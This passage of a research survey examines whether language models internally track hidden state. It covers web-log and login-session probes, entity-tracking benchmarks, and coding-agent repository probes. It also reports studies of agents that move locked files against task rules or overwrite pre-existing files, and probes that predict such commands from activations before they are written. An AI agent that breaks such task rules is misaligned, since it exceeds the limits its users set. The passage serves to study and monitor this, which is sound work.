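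As predicted, probes recovered the size of the first response better from the trained model than from the untrained one, by 0.17. For the running count the gap was 0.29, far above the limit. Part of that gap could be an artefact. The count tends to rise as a session goes on, and a trained model represents position more sharply than an untrained one, so a probe might estimate the count from position. The experimenter checked this by probing only at the fifth position and, separately, by removing from the count whatever position could explain. The gap was still 0.22 under the stricter check. These checks were not pre-registered, but they made the prediction harder to reject.

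The model's activations contained a running count that the experimenter had expected it not to compute. This is good evidence that the count can be decoded, but no evidence that the model uses it, since the experimenter reports no intervention on the count.

### Was the count useless?

The failed prediction is evidence against the rule only if the count doesn't help the model predict the next token. The count probably does help, because a website visitor who has already downloaded several large images is more likely to download another than one who has been reading short text pages.

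Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all visitors are heavy users, who get a large response to 50% of their requests on average, and the other half are light users, who get one to 10%. After five small responses, the visitor is probably a light user, and the chance that the next response is large is 0.12. After three large responses and two small ones, the visitor is almost certainly a heavy user, and the chance is 0.49. In this simple case, a reader of the log needs only the number of requests and the number of large responses to make the best possible prediction. The running count is then part of the belief state, and the theory of optimal prediction would lead one to expect the prediction to fail.

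The count may also take little computation. An attention head that averages over all earlier tokens gives the share of large responses, much as the first attention step gives the position in the grid walks described earlier. Combining that share with the position in the session gives the count. A model might therefore represent the count even if doing so reduces the loss only slightly.

The project's controls could help decide between these explanations. For each kind of data, the experimenter trained models on the real text and on two scrambled versions. One shuffles the tokens within each sequence, which keeps the sequence's contents but loses their order. The other shuffles tokens across the whole collection, so the contents of each sequence are arbitrary too. A model trained on scrambled text is a stricter control than an untrained one because it has learned which tokens are common but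 not how they fit together. If a probe scores 85% on the normal model and 80% on one trained with shuffled sequences, most of its success comes from word statistics.

The three versions behaved as intended on Bach's music. The model predicted a next note within seven semitones of the previous one 96% of the time when trained on the real music, 64% when trained on sequences with their own notes shuffled, and 56% when trained on notes shuffled across all pieces.

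Shuffling inside a session doesn't change the total number of large responses, so the running count of a visitor's large responses would still help to predict later ones. Shuffling across sessions removes the differences between visitors and makes the count useless. If a probe could read the count after the first kind of shuffling but not the second, the model would probably be counting because the count helps it predict. If the probe could read the count equally well after both, carry-through or averaging that takes little compute would be the better explanation. For the web logs, however, the experimenter reports only how the probe results compare with those from an untrained network.

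How much the web-log model learned is also uncertain. The experimenter reports a perplexity between 1.54 and 1.58 for all three versions of the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, and a value of 1.5 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 1.5 equally likely tokens. If the figures are right, the real order of the tokens hardly helped prediction, which would be surprising for web requests. The experimenter also notes that the web-log model, unlike the Othello and music models, had no test of whether its predicted steps were valid.

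Only one successful advance prediction supports carry-through, the one about the size of the first response. The maze result was not an advance prediction, because it prompted the idea. The first response also indicates what kind of visitor this is, which could explain the successful prediction instead. The experimenter gave carry-through only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test.

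### Six states of a login session

A second experiment, from August 2026, used a pretrained language model and a login system whose states the experimenter defined exactly. The system resembles Ana's but has simpler rules. A user can always read but must log in to write. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the failure count. A session is in one of six states: logged in; logged out with zero, one or two failures; locked; or "rule broken", which a session can never leave. As in Ana's log, the third failure prints the same error as the first two.

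The experimenter generated about 4,000 agent sessions with tool calls, results and irrelevant turns, and had Qwen2.5-1.5B read them without taking any actions. The experimenter then trained a linear probe to predict the current state from the model's activations at each event, using separate sessions for training and testing. The probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a text-only baseline and 20% for always guessing the most common state.

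Some of the remaining gap could come from better counting of events, so the experimenter looked separately at cases where only the order of events determines the state. For example, a failure followed by a login and a logout leaves zero failures, but the same events with the failure last leave one. Without knowing the order, the best possible strategy is to guess the more common outcome for each set of events, which is right in 60.4% of these cases. The probe was right in 80.8% and the text-only baseline in 53%.

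The activations therefore reflect the order of events. But the model could produce such activations without following the session step by step. If the most recent relevant event is a successful login, the user is logged in unless some rule has been broken, and a single attention lookup can find that event. The 60.4% ceiling doesn't apply to a classifier that is given the tally of events plus the latest login, logout or failure. Comparing the probe with such a classifier would show how much of the 20-point lead comes from this shortcut.

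Other checks made the result more credible. The same probe did much worse on a network with random weights, especially in its deeper layers. In a control task, the transcripts were given meaningless labels tied to their wording, and the results suggested that a probe on the early layers could memorise phrasing. So the experimenter used layer 18 for the main results, although layer 4 gave the highest accuracy.

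### Two failures or three

The probe recognised "logged in" and "zero failures" 96% of the time but "two failures" only 70% of the time, mostly confusing it with "locked". In cases where order matters, when the probe had to choose between just these two states, it was right 50.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. No layer did meaningfully better. In a second set of sessions, which used different wording and stated the rules at the start, accuracy rose only to 56%.

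The probe's accuracy varied with the number of irrelevant filler turns after the last failed login. It correctly identified "two failures" in 82% of cases immediately after the second failure, but in only 34% after two to four filler turns and 10% after five to eight. For locked accounts, accuracy rose from 59% right after the last failure to as high as 96% after more filler. The experimenter interprets this as the model's confidence that the account is locked increasing as the session goes on.

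The two sets of figures suggest that after a long stretch of filler, the probe answers "locked" almost regardless of the true state. A simpler explanation is that it may have learned to do this from its training data. A locked account stays locked, and its user can do little except read, so long quiet stretches after a failure may simply be more common in locked sessions. A probe without a usable count would then often be right to answer "locked" whenever the last failure is far back. It is easy to check whether the generated sessions have this imbalance, and training the probe on equal numbers of locked and unlocked examples at each distance from the last failure would remove it.

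Right after a failure, the average of 82% and 59% is about 70%, so the probe seems to have had some information to use at that point. That information may have been just a count of failures, since these figures include sessions in which the order doesn't matter. It might also fade as more events follow. If an attention head averages over all events, two failures among four events give 0.5 and three give 0.75. Among twelve events the values are 0.17 and 0.25, which are harder for a linear probe to tell apart. This mechanism is a guess, but it would explain why filler makes the two states look alike.

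### Checking a probe against its twin

When a probe gives the wrong state, either the model has encoded the wrong state or it has encoded nothing clear and the probe is guessing. The probe's confidence doesn't distinguish these cases, because it was 79 to 93% on the errors under study. The experimenter instead used a *split-half check*, training two new probes on separate halves of the training data and comparing their answers where the original probe was wrong. If the model has encoded a definite but wrong state, both probes should give that same state. If it has encoded nothing clear, their answers should depend on chance differences between the two halves.

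The two probes agreed in only 34% of these cases. Across all 29 pairs of states that the original probe had confused, the highest agreement was 62%. The experimenter concludes that the model did not represent a wrong count and that the information was "genuinely not stored".

The check takes little compute and shows that these confident errors shouldn't be treated as the model's beliefs. If the probe's answers are guesses when it confuses two failures with a lock, its drift towards "locked" can't show that the model is growing more certain either. The drift is also hard to reconcile with the 34% agreement between the two new probes, because a steady drift towards one answer should appear in both and make them agree more often. Two probes that chose between two states by independent, fair coin flips would agree half the time, so 34% suggests that they had learned different biases or were spreading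 their answers over other states too. It would help to know whether both halves show the drift.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that the model doesn't store the count. A linear probe can miss information stored in a form other than the one it tests for, as the first probes of Othello-GPT did. Neither checking every layer nor training two probes of the same kind fixes this. The probe also read the activations at only one position for each event, so it would miss a count that the model computes by looking up the failures only when the count is needed. The count isn't needed at a filler turn.

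The main set of sessions also did not state that a third failure locks the account, so the model had no basis for treating that failure as special, although it could still have kept a count. The version with the rules stated is the fairer test, and the 56% there is the strongest evidence against a readable count. This doesn't contradict the web-log result, though, because it comes from one small model that had not trained on this login system. The web-log model had trained on its own kind of log, and the experimenter used a non-linear probe. A rough count is also enough to estimate how often a visitor gets large responses, whereas determining whether an account is locked requires distinguishing two failures from three.

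The login study most needs a test of behaviour. The experimenter had planned to tempt the model into breaking a rule and see whether the probe could predict it, but dropped the plan when the probe did no better than chance. A simpler test, with no probe, would state the rules, have the user fail two or three times, then add a login attempt with the correct password and compare the probabilities the model gives to success and to refusal. If success is more likely after two failures and refusal after three, the model can count to three early enough to use the result in its prediction. Patching activations between the two sessions at the failures, the filler turns and the final attempt would then show where the count comes from.

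## Probing pretrained models for the state of stories, programs and repositories

The model in the login study had learned from general text and code, and the experimenter tested what it represented about a system it had never seen. Researchers have studied similar questions in pretrained models since at least 2021, starting with text adventures, whose transcripts look much like shell sessions. The player types an action after a `>`, the game prints a reply, and much of the state goes unmentioned. For example, if a chest holds only a key and the player takes it, the chest is empty even if the game doesn't print that.

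In the study with the coloured liquids, described earlier, Li and colleagues also probed two models, BART and T5, on such games. Both models had been trained on general text and then on game transcripts. The probe classified each fact about an object or pair of objects as true, false or unknown, the last because the player may not have seen every room. With T5, it got all the facts right for 96.9% of objects and pairs, and the entire state right in 53.8% of cases. A baseline that gave every object its most common final state, without reading the transcript, scored 81.8% and 1.8%. The states of most objects are easy to guess, so the entire-state score is more informative.

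Training on general text helped more than training on the games. T5 scored 94.3% per object without any training on game transcripts, while the best network trained only on game transcripts scored 81.2%.

The researchers also edited T5's representation of the state in the liquids stories. They prepared two stories with the same beakers, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second drained. Then they replaced the activations for the second beaker's description in the first story with those from the second story. Neither story described both beakers as empty, but 75% of the instructions T5 wrote after the edit made sense if both were, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unedited stories. This is evidence that T5 uses the representation.

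The result for BART and T5 doesn't carry over directly to current chat models. BART and T5 read their input with an encoder, which lets the activations at a beaker's opening description reflect everything that happens later in the text. In a model that processes each token using only the text up to that point, those activations are fixed before the model reads that the beaker was drained, so the updated contents would have to be represented elsewhere.

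### Boxes that nothing has touched

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) traced most of the 2021 probes' accuracy to trivial cases, according to Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. Kim and Schuster also designed a harder test. The text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

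If no operation has affected a box, a model can answer correctly by copying the opening description. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, therefore split the scores by the number of operations on the box. Llama 7B was right 97.9% of the time for untouched boxes and 4.3% of the time for the others. Its overall score of 28.7% is not close to its accuracy in either case. A test of file tracking needs the same split, because most files in a session don't change.

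In the original study, Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3.5 could follow some changes while GPT-3 could not, and concluded that training on text alone doesn't bring out the ability. They suspected that training on code did, since writing correct code requires keeping track of variables. The 2024 follow-up compared models with versions of themselves that had trained further on code. The code versions of Llama 2 were clearly better at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and so was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on two trillion extra tokens. The smallest Llama 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Gemma gained little. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama tuned to follow instructions, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit. But the code models had also trained for longer, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of code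 from that of more training.

Drożdż and Heilbron found state tracking in much smaller models with no special training on code. Their test used short stories in which people carry objects between places, and they counted a model as correct if it gave the right final location a higher probability than a wrong one. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter model already matched the human participants, who had 40 seconds to read each story and scored 79.3% on equivalent multiple-choice questions. Replacing the objects' names with invented words made little difference, so the models weren't just guessing where such objects usually belong.

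These results conflict less than they seem to. An object's final location is usually the last place the story mentions with it, so a single look-up can find it. Listing a box's contents requires combining every operation that added or removed something. In shell terms, the story task is like finding where one file ended up, while the boxes task is like predicting the output of `ls`.

### How a model removes something

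Pretrained models seem to work out a box's contents only when asked about it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* supports this with evidence mainly from CodeLlama-13B. At the last token before the answer, a probe for which box each mentioned object was in scored below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. A probe for whether an object was in the box being asked about scored nearly 0.9, with chance at 0.5. The researchers also couldn't decode the updated contents at the operations themselves.

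The researchers did find a kind of tag at "remove" instructions. A probe could use the activations at either the object's name or the box number to detect that the object had left a particular box. When the researchers erased this information at the object's name, the model listed the object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. So the model uses the tag attached to the object, which doesn't specify a box, and doesn't use the more precise information a few tokens later.

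This shortcut is harmless in the original test because every object exists only once and nothing comes back after removal. The researchers correctly predicted that it would fail in three other situations. The percentages are how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't hold it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
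| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best single layer fixed roughly 60 to 75% of the failures in the first two situations. It helped less in the third, where the model also has to get the order of two operations right.

The second row has a shell counterpart. Real projects contain many files named `config.json` or `README.md` in different directories. If a model handled `rm old/config.json` the way CodeLlama handles the pill, it would become less likely to list `config.json` in another directory that still contains a file with that name. Tests that use unique file names would not detect this error.

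### State that the task needs

A planning experiment from 2024 suggests another reason why probes disagree. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung had a model control an agent that moves along a row of containers, picking up and putting down objects until they match a target arrangement. They then probed for the state at several levels of *abstraction*, which differ in which states they treat as the same. The most detailed level keeps everything needed to predict what any action will do. A coarser one keeps only how good each action is for reaching the goal, and the coarsest keeps only the best next action.

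Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters succeeded in 3% of cases when given only examples in the prompt, and in 88% after fine-tuning. Models that could do the task tended to represent facts such as which object to handle next and in which direction it lay, and represented the full arrangement less often. Similarly, an agent changing a port number might represent which file to edit next, even if a probe for the directory's contents finds little.

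This also affects how to interpret the Othello results, because the legal moves in a position determine most of the board. A model that represents only the legal moves therefore has nearly the same information as one that represents the whole game. The planning result may not extend to terminal text. The planners were fine-tuned to produce action sequences, which favors keeping goal-related facts, while training a model to predict terminal output as well should favor keeping more.

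### Values already in the prompt

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ask the more basic question of what a probe would score if its only information about the state were which values the text mentions.

Most of their experiments use simple pairs of entities and tasks. A prompt gives each of several entities a one-word task, adds some distracting text and then asks for one entity's task. There are 25 possible tasks, so a blind guess is right 4% of the time, which the paper calls pool chance. Guessing only among the tasks that appear in the prompt raises this to 16.7% with six pairs, the *present-set baseline*. A probe could therefore score about four times pool chance without learning which task belongs to which entity.

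Measured against the stricter baseline, the pairs became readable during training in the Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but never reliably so in the two smaller models. One of those was the 410-million-parameter model that matched people on stories. Although the tasks differ, this suggests that success at one kind of tracking is weak evidence of success at another.

In a separate implementation on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a probe identified the right task 97% of the time by the end of training, while the model's own answer was right 61% of the time. On the questions the model got wrong, the probe was still right in 95% of cases. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that a model's output can contain information about the right answer even when its top answer is wrong, so these results don't establish that the model fails to pass the answer on to its output. For example,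 a model might always score the first of two options higher, but give the second a higher score when it is correct than when it is wrong. The top answer would then be uninformative, but the two scores together would show which option was correct. When the researchers trained one decoder on the final activations and another on the scores for the possible answers, they detected no advantage for the activations on the fully trained model's errors.

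They also tried to correct the errors by pushing the activations towards the probe's answer. This raised accuracy over all questions from 32% to 75% late in training, but lowered it slightly at an early checkpoint. At that early checkpoint, pushing towards the correct answer fixed 239 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the probe's answer fixed only 56. So changing the activations could already steer the output, and a poor choice of target may explain much of the early failure. These results don't show that the model uses the same direction when nobody intervenes.

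Later training can also make a probe less reliable, so a probe that works on one version of a model needs to be checked again on the next. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, one model's recall with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%, while newly trained probes showed no trend. In a related test, a probe trained before the reinforcement learning and never updated dropped from 86% to 71%, while one retrained at each checkpoint dropped only to 79%.

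### What happened with real code

The pairs are written in the prompt, so finding them only requires retrieval. The researchers also examined a harder case, in which a probe must find a value that a program produces. They ran real Python solutions to programming exercises with a tracer to record a variable's final value, and tested four code models that predicted such values correctly 70 to 75% of the time.

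There were ten possible answers, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Before the experiment, the researchers set a threshold of twice that rate, and three of the four probes easily exceeded it, scoring 2.8 to 3.7 times chance. But some of the values appear in the programs themselves, and guessing at random among those would be right about 31% of the time. That is 3.1 times chance, which would also have exceeded the threshold. These three probes scored only 0.9 to 1.2 times as well as this kind of guessing.

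The causal test also failed on real code. With the synthetic pairs, the researchers pushed the activations towards the probe's answer and, as a control, towards a wrong answer. Pushing towards the wrong answer did harm in all 18 runs, as it should. On real code, it also repaired some errors in every model. In the clearest case, the repair rate was 49% for the probe's answer and 33% for the wrong one. When there are only about three possible values, pushing the model away from its mistake may often produce the right value by chance.

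On the boxes task, probes found an object's original location in 54 to 87% of cases but its current location in only 0 to 29%. A test on a benchmark of program outputs was also negative, but each model made only 7 to 12 errors, fewer than the minimum of 40 the researchers had set in advance.

One experiment gave the opposite result, and it is the paper's best evidence for tracked state. Six models followed a variable through Python programs, and when a model gave the wrong value, a probe found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as the present-set baseline. The paper's description of this result is puzzling. A score can't exceed 100%, so a multiple of 9.3 requires at least ten candidate values. But the paper also describes the correct value as absent from the surface of the prompt, in which case a guess among the values shown could never be right. Both can be true only if the value appears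 somewhere in the program but not beside the variable. The probe also never did better than the model's own output scores.

### Why this matters for files

The nine-command session has the same problem. It mentions two ports, 80 and 443. A probe trained to pick the port in `app.conf` from ten common ports could score 50%, five times chance, by guessing randomly between those two. Even a score of 90% could come from a probe that has learned to prefer the number associated with a file that later appears in an `mv` command.

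Probes for facts with two possible values have a similar problem. A probe for whether `notes.txt` exists might only detect that the name appears after `rm`, in which case it would be wrong once the user created the file again.

One remedy is to ask about values that no line contains. For example, if three commands each append a line to an initially empty file, the file has three lines, but the transcript need not contain the number 3. Another is to give every transcript the same names and values and change only the order of the moves. Detecting which names and values appear then doesn't help, so a probe has to pick up something about order to beat the baseline. The probe must still beat the text-only baseline, since a classifier that reads the words in sequence can learn some of the same patterns.

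### Readable before it is usable

A model may hold a correct value in a form that it cannot yet use. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to read the answer. They also copied the activations at the last token into a second prompt that contained the question but not the program, and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation. If the model produced the right digit, those layers could use the copied activations.

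In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first succeeded on average 10.7 layers before both methods succeeded together, a gap of more than a third of the model's layers. Part of this gap may be due to chance, because a probe that guesses afresh at every layer will sometimes hit the right digit early. The results held when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row, but a probe that kept predicting a digit visible in the program could also pass that check.

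The interventions are more convincing. In some programs, the model reached a usable correct answer at a middle layer and then gave a wrong one. Restoring the earlier activations at a later layer corrected the answer in about 48% of these cases. In other programs, the answer was readable but never became usable, and moving the readable version to the last few layers corrected the answer in 22 to 38% of cases. For a terminal, this means that when a model makes a wrong prediction even though a probe finds the correct file contents, later layers may never have used those contents or may have overwritten them.

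### Repository state or task difficulty

Coding agents work in repositories with thousands of files, most of which they never open. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, probed Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B while the models fixed bugs in real repositories. They collected 22,714 runs on tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, saved the code after every edit, and checked four properties of each saved version. They then trained linear probes to predict the results of these checks from the agent's activations as it wrote.

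The scores below are AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each score comes from the best layer.

| Property of the current code | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
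| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Fails a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Three controls support these figures. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. No task appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes couldn't memorise which tasks the agent solves. Probes for the second and third properties still scored between about 0.6 and 0.8 when trained on one benchmark and tested on the other.

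What the controls don't rule out is that the probes are reading something simpler than the state of the code. By definition, the last two properties are false until the agent makes its first edit, and bug-fixing tasks normally start with the benchmark's tests failing. A probe that could tell only whether the agent had started editing would do well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the text comes before the first edit, and that half of the rest comes when the code passes. All the positive cases then come after the first edit, along with a third of the negative ones. A probe that knows only "before" or "after" ranks two-thirds of the pairs correctly and ties on the others, for an AUC of

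$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\approx 0.83$$

The real proportions are surely different, but a baseline given the step number and the number of edits so far would show how much of the result this explains. The agent's own test runs also print results, so a text-only baseline could get a good deal of information from them.

Compilation looks especially doubtful as evidence of an internal representation. SWE-Bench-Pro includes several programming languages, and its code fails to compile much more often than the mostly valid Python in the other benchmark. For Laguna, the compilation probe already scored 0.76 after the first layer, close to its best score of 0.78, so it may be detecting the language or the kind of project. The tests-pass probe for Qwen improved more, from about 0.65 after the first layer to 0.83 in the middle of the network. The later layers therefore add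 information, which could be about the state of the code or about how the task is going.

More surprisingly, Silva and colleagues claim that the activations contain information about edits the agent hasn't written yet. They trained separate probes to predict whether the code would pass its tests a given number of steps later. For Laguna on SWE-Bench-Pro, the AUC fell from about 0.82 for the current code to 0.65 at 25 steps, then levelled off near 0.60 through 50 steps. The corresponding figures on the other benchmark were 0.77, 0.55 and 0.52. The researchers call how far ahead the probes can predict the agent's "latent programming horizon" and put it at roughly 25 steps.

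But a typical run in the data has 52 steps and only two edits, and the label doesn't change between edits. The code 25 steps later is often the same as the current code, so predicting it may require no foresight. The look-ahead test used only longer runs, which probably contain more edits, but any stretch without an edit has the same problem. A fairer test would keep only the cases in which an edit changes the label between the current step and the predicted one.

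Task difficulty could explain the part of the signal that never fades. An agent is more likely to have passing code in 50 steps if the bug is easy, whatever the files contain now. Testing the probe on tasks it wasn't trained on doesn't rule this out, because different tasks can show the same signs of difficulty. The existing data could settle the question, because the researchers ran each task up to ten times. One could compare runs on the same bug, at the same step and after the same number of edits, where one version of the code passes and another fails. A probe that could still distinguish them would be responding to the code or to what the agent had learned about it. Even that would show only that the information can be decoded, since the researchers, as they acknowledge, made no interventions.

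### An edit before the command exists

A smaller study of bash sessions handles several of these problems better. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Sarfati asks whether it can be predicted from the model's activations that an agent's next command will change or delete a file that existed before the agent started. A program produced the labels by comparing every file's contents on disk after each command with a snapshot from the start.

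In Sarfati's first attempt, the agent had a special tool for editing files as well as bash. The probe reached an AUC of 0.981, but a scorer given only the choice of tool reached 0.959. So he removed the editing tool and collected 300 new runs, with 7,914 bash commands and 546 overwrites. He paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same kind, such as another Python script, from a similar point in a different run. He then tested the probe on four repositories that were not in its training data.

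The probe read the activations at the marker that opens a tool call, before the model had written any of the command. It scored 0.986 on 350 commands. A scorer with only the step number, the prompt length and whether the model had written any reasoning got 0.576, so progress through the task can't explain the probe's score. In more than half of the cases the model had written no reasoning, and the probe still scored 0.978. Where the model had written reasoning, the probe scored 0.994, while a word-count classifier and a language model, both given that reasoning, each scored 0.893. Neither saw the earlier commands and output, however. A classifier with the whole transcript might do much better, because an agent that has just printed the lines it needs to change is probably about to change them.

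The probe's mistakes suggest that it detects a plan to edit a file rather than anything about the disk. Most of its five false alarms were attempted edits that failed, for example because a search pattern didn't match. It also flagged 24 of 40 edits to files that the agent had created itself, which were labeled harmless.

In one run, the agent planned to patch a file but started its command with a stray `cd /`, so its Python script couldn't find the file and nothing changed. It then ran essentially the same script without the `cd`, and three files changed. No probe of the machine's state before the two commands could have predicted the difference, because the difference was in a command the agent hadn't yet written.

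The probe's 11 misses are more relevant to system state. In most of them, a file was overwritten indirectly, such as by a `git stash` inside a test run or by a script the agent had saved in `/tmp` several turns earlier. A reader has to remember what the script contains to see that running it will change a file in the repository.

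## An agent that must remember which files are locked

Each study of a pretrained model so far has been strongest on one of the three claims, and the tasks and models differ too much to combine the results. In a simulated shell, Mouseli and Moayedi tested all three claims on one hidden fact, whether a file is locked. They recorded which files an agent tried to move, asked it which files were locked, and probed and patched its activations.

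### One episode, step by step

The file system has three log files, `alpha.log`, `beta.log` and `gamma.log`, and a fourth file, `report.txt`. Each is in `/logs` or `/archive`, and each is locked or unlocked. The agent gives one command per turn, for up to eight turns. Its task is to move every unlocked log file to `/archive`, never touch a locked file, and leave `report.txt` locked at the end.

The opening text lists whether each file is locked. After that, `ls` shows only file names, `stat` prints one file's lock status, and `lock` and `unlock` print only "ok". After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The transcript shows which file changed but not its new status.

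Qwen3-8B produced the episode below without written reasoning. `alpha.log` and `report.txt` are already in `/archive`, so the table covers only the other two files. The last two columns are not part of the text.

| Turn | Command | Printed output | `beta.log` | `gamma.log` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | the lock of every file | locked | locked |
| 1 | `cd /logs` | now in /logs | locked | locked |
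| 2 | `ls` | beta.log, gamma.log; lock toggled on gamma.log | locked | **unlocked** |
| 3 | `stat gamma.log` | unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| 4 | `mv gamma.log` | moved; lock toggled on beta.log | **unlocked** | unlocked |
| 5 | `stat beta.log` | unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
| 6 | `mv beta.log` | moved; lock toggled on beta.log | **locked** | unlocked |
| 7 | `stat beta.log` | locked | locked | unlocked |
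| 8 | `done` | | locked | unlocked |

The agent completed the task, but it used three turns to check locks with `stat`, so it never had to infer whether a file was locked. It could have skipped all three checks by tracking the earlier events. For example, `gamma.log` started locked and toggled once, so it was unlocked and safe to move at turn 3.

The visible history determines exactly which files are locked in every episode, so missing information can't explain an error. A file's lock state is its last stated value, reversed if an odd number of toggles followed. This is the parity problem again, with at most three toggles.

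### Commands with and without written reasoning

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. With the same weights, each model can either write out reasoning before a command or give the command directly. Mouseli and Moayedi counted every attempt to move or delete a file in `/logs`, and called it a violation if the file was locked. They also varied how much of the agent's earlier text stayed in the prompt, but always kept the past commands and their output.

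| Model | Reasoning before each command | Earlier text kept | Violations | Rate | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | commands only | 130 of 570 | 22.8% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | commands only | 14 of 737 | 1.9% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | commands and short notes | 17 of 740 | 2.3% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | everything | 10 of 696 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | no | commands only | 72 of 474 | 15.2% | 35% |
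| Qwen3.5-9B | yes | commands only | 20 of 415 | 4.8% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | yes | commands and short notes | 14 of 382 | 3.7% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | yes | everything | 13 of 379 | 3.4% | 65% |

Reasoning agents broke the rule less often and also finished the task more often, so they weren't simply avoiding moves. Deleting the reasoning after every turn made little difference to violations, so the agent doesn't need a running record of the locks in an episode this short. It can work them out again from the history each time. But in episodes twice as long, keeping all the reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, compared with 28.5% for direct commands.

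Failures to follow toggles account for only a minority of the 22.8%. Direct agents checked files often, running almost three `stat` commands per episode. Qwen3-8B made 245 direct attempts at files whose lock had toggled at some point, and in 210 of them a later output or the agent's own command had already established the lock's value. The remaining 35 or so attempts depended on inferring a lock state the agent had not seen.

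Likewise, 106 of the 112 violations at log files were at files whose last stated value was "locked", with no toggle since. The agent tried to move these files even though the text gave their correct, current value. So the large drop in violations mostly measures how much reasoning helps an agent follow the rule. Evidence about hidden state has to come from cases selected to test it.

Toggle announcements may still contribute indirectly, by interfering with how agents use facts that haven't changed. No agent in the main runs broke the rule before the first toggle, which is consistent with this. But agents run only two commands before that toggle, and may well use them for `cd` and `ls`. Nobody has tested the idea.

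### Asking which files are locked

To find out what the model would answer, the researchers added a question about one file to 400 saved histories and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s = \log p(\text{locked}) - \log p(\text{unlocked})$$

They scored these answers by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC in the repository study. Here it is the chance that a random locked file gets a higher $s$ than a random unlocked one. Suppose two locked files get 3 and −1, and two unlocked files get 1 and −2. The locked file has the higher $s$ in three of the four possible pairs (all except −1 and 1), so the AUROC is 0.75.

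A score below 0.5 means that the answers carry information about the locks but tend to be the opposite of the true state. A model that always repeated the last written value would score 1 on files that hadn't toggled and 0 on files that had toggled once.

| Model | Last written value | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | current | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | outdated (odd number of toggles) | 0.28 | 0.77 |
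| Qwen3.5-9B | current | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | outdated (odd number of toggles) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Qwen3-8B's direct answers are close to those of a model that copies. It put 72% of the pairs in the wrong order on outdated values. A separate test supports this reading. When the researchers reversed every visible statement of a file's lock status, the AUROC for `beta.log` dropped to 0.17, compared with 0.93 on the original text. For `alpha.log` it dropped to 0.24, compared with 0.88.

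An average over all files would have hidden the problem. Qwen3-8B's overall score of 0.87 looks like decent state tracking because most of the written values were still current. The 0.56 for Qwen3.5-9B is harder to interpret, since the model could either be ignoring toggled files or be copying in some cases and updating in others.

### Reading the lock from the activations

Linear probes showed little sign that Qwen3-8B's activations contain a file's current lock state when the model's answer is wrong. Across files and layers, the probes' AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.97 when the written value was still current, but between 0.47 and 0.69 after an odd number of toggles.

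Across all cases, the probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the text-only baseline. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on locked files and the accuracy on unlocked files. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. A rule that just repeats the last written value scored 0.76.

Another test used pairs of histories that differ only in whether a file starts locked. The lock then toggles once in both. The text-only baseline put all 122 Qwen3-8B pairs in the wrong order, as expected, because the only word that differs gives the outdated state. A probe at layer 8 got 11% right, and one at layer 20 got 51%. The bias toward the old state therefore seems to disappear in the middle layers without a bias toward the new state replacing it. The best probe on Qwen3.5-9B got 65% right on a smaller set of 65 pairs, which is at most weak evidence of updating.

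The probes may understate what the model can do. They read a single token, just before the model began writing its reasoning, and a model that is about to work out the locks in writing doesn't need to represent them yet. In most of the training cases, the lock state written in the text was also probably still correct, so a probe could do well by finding the written state instead of the true one. Training a probe only on toggled files would remove that shortcut.

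### A correct table and an unsafe command

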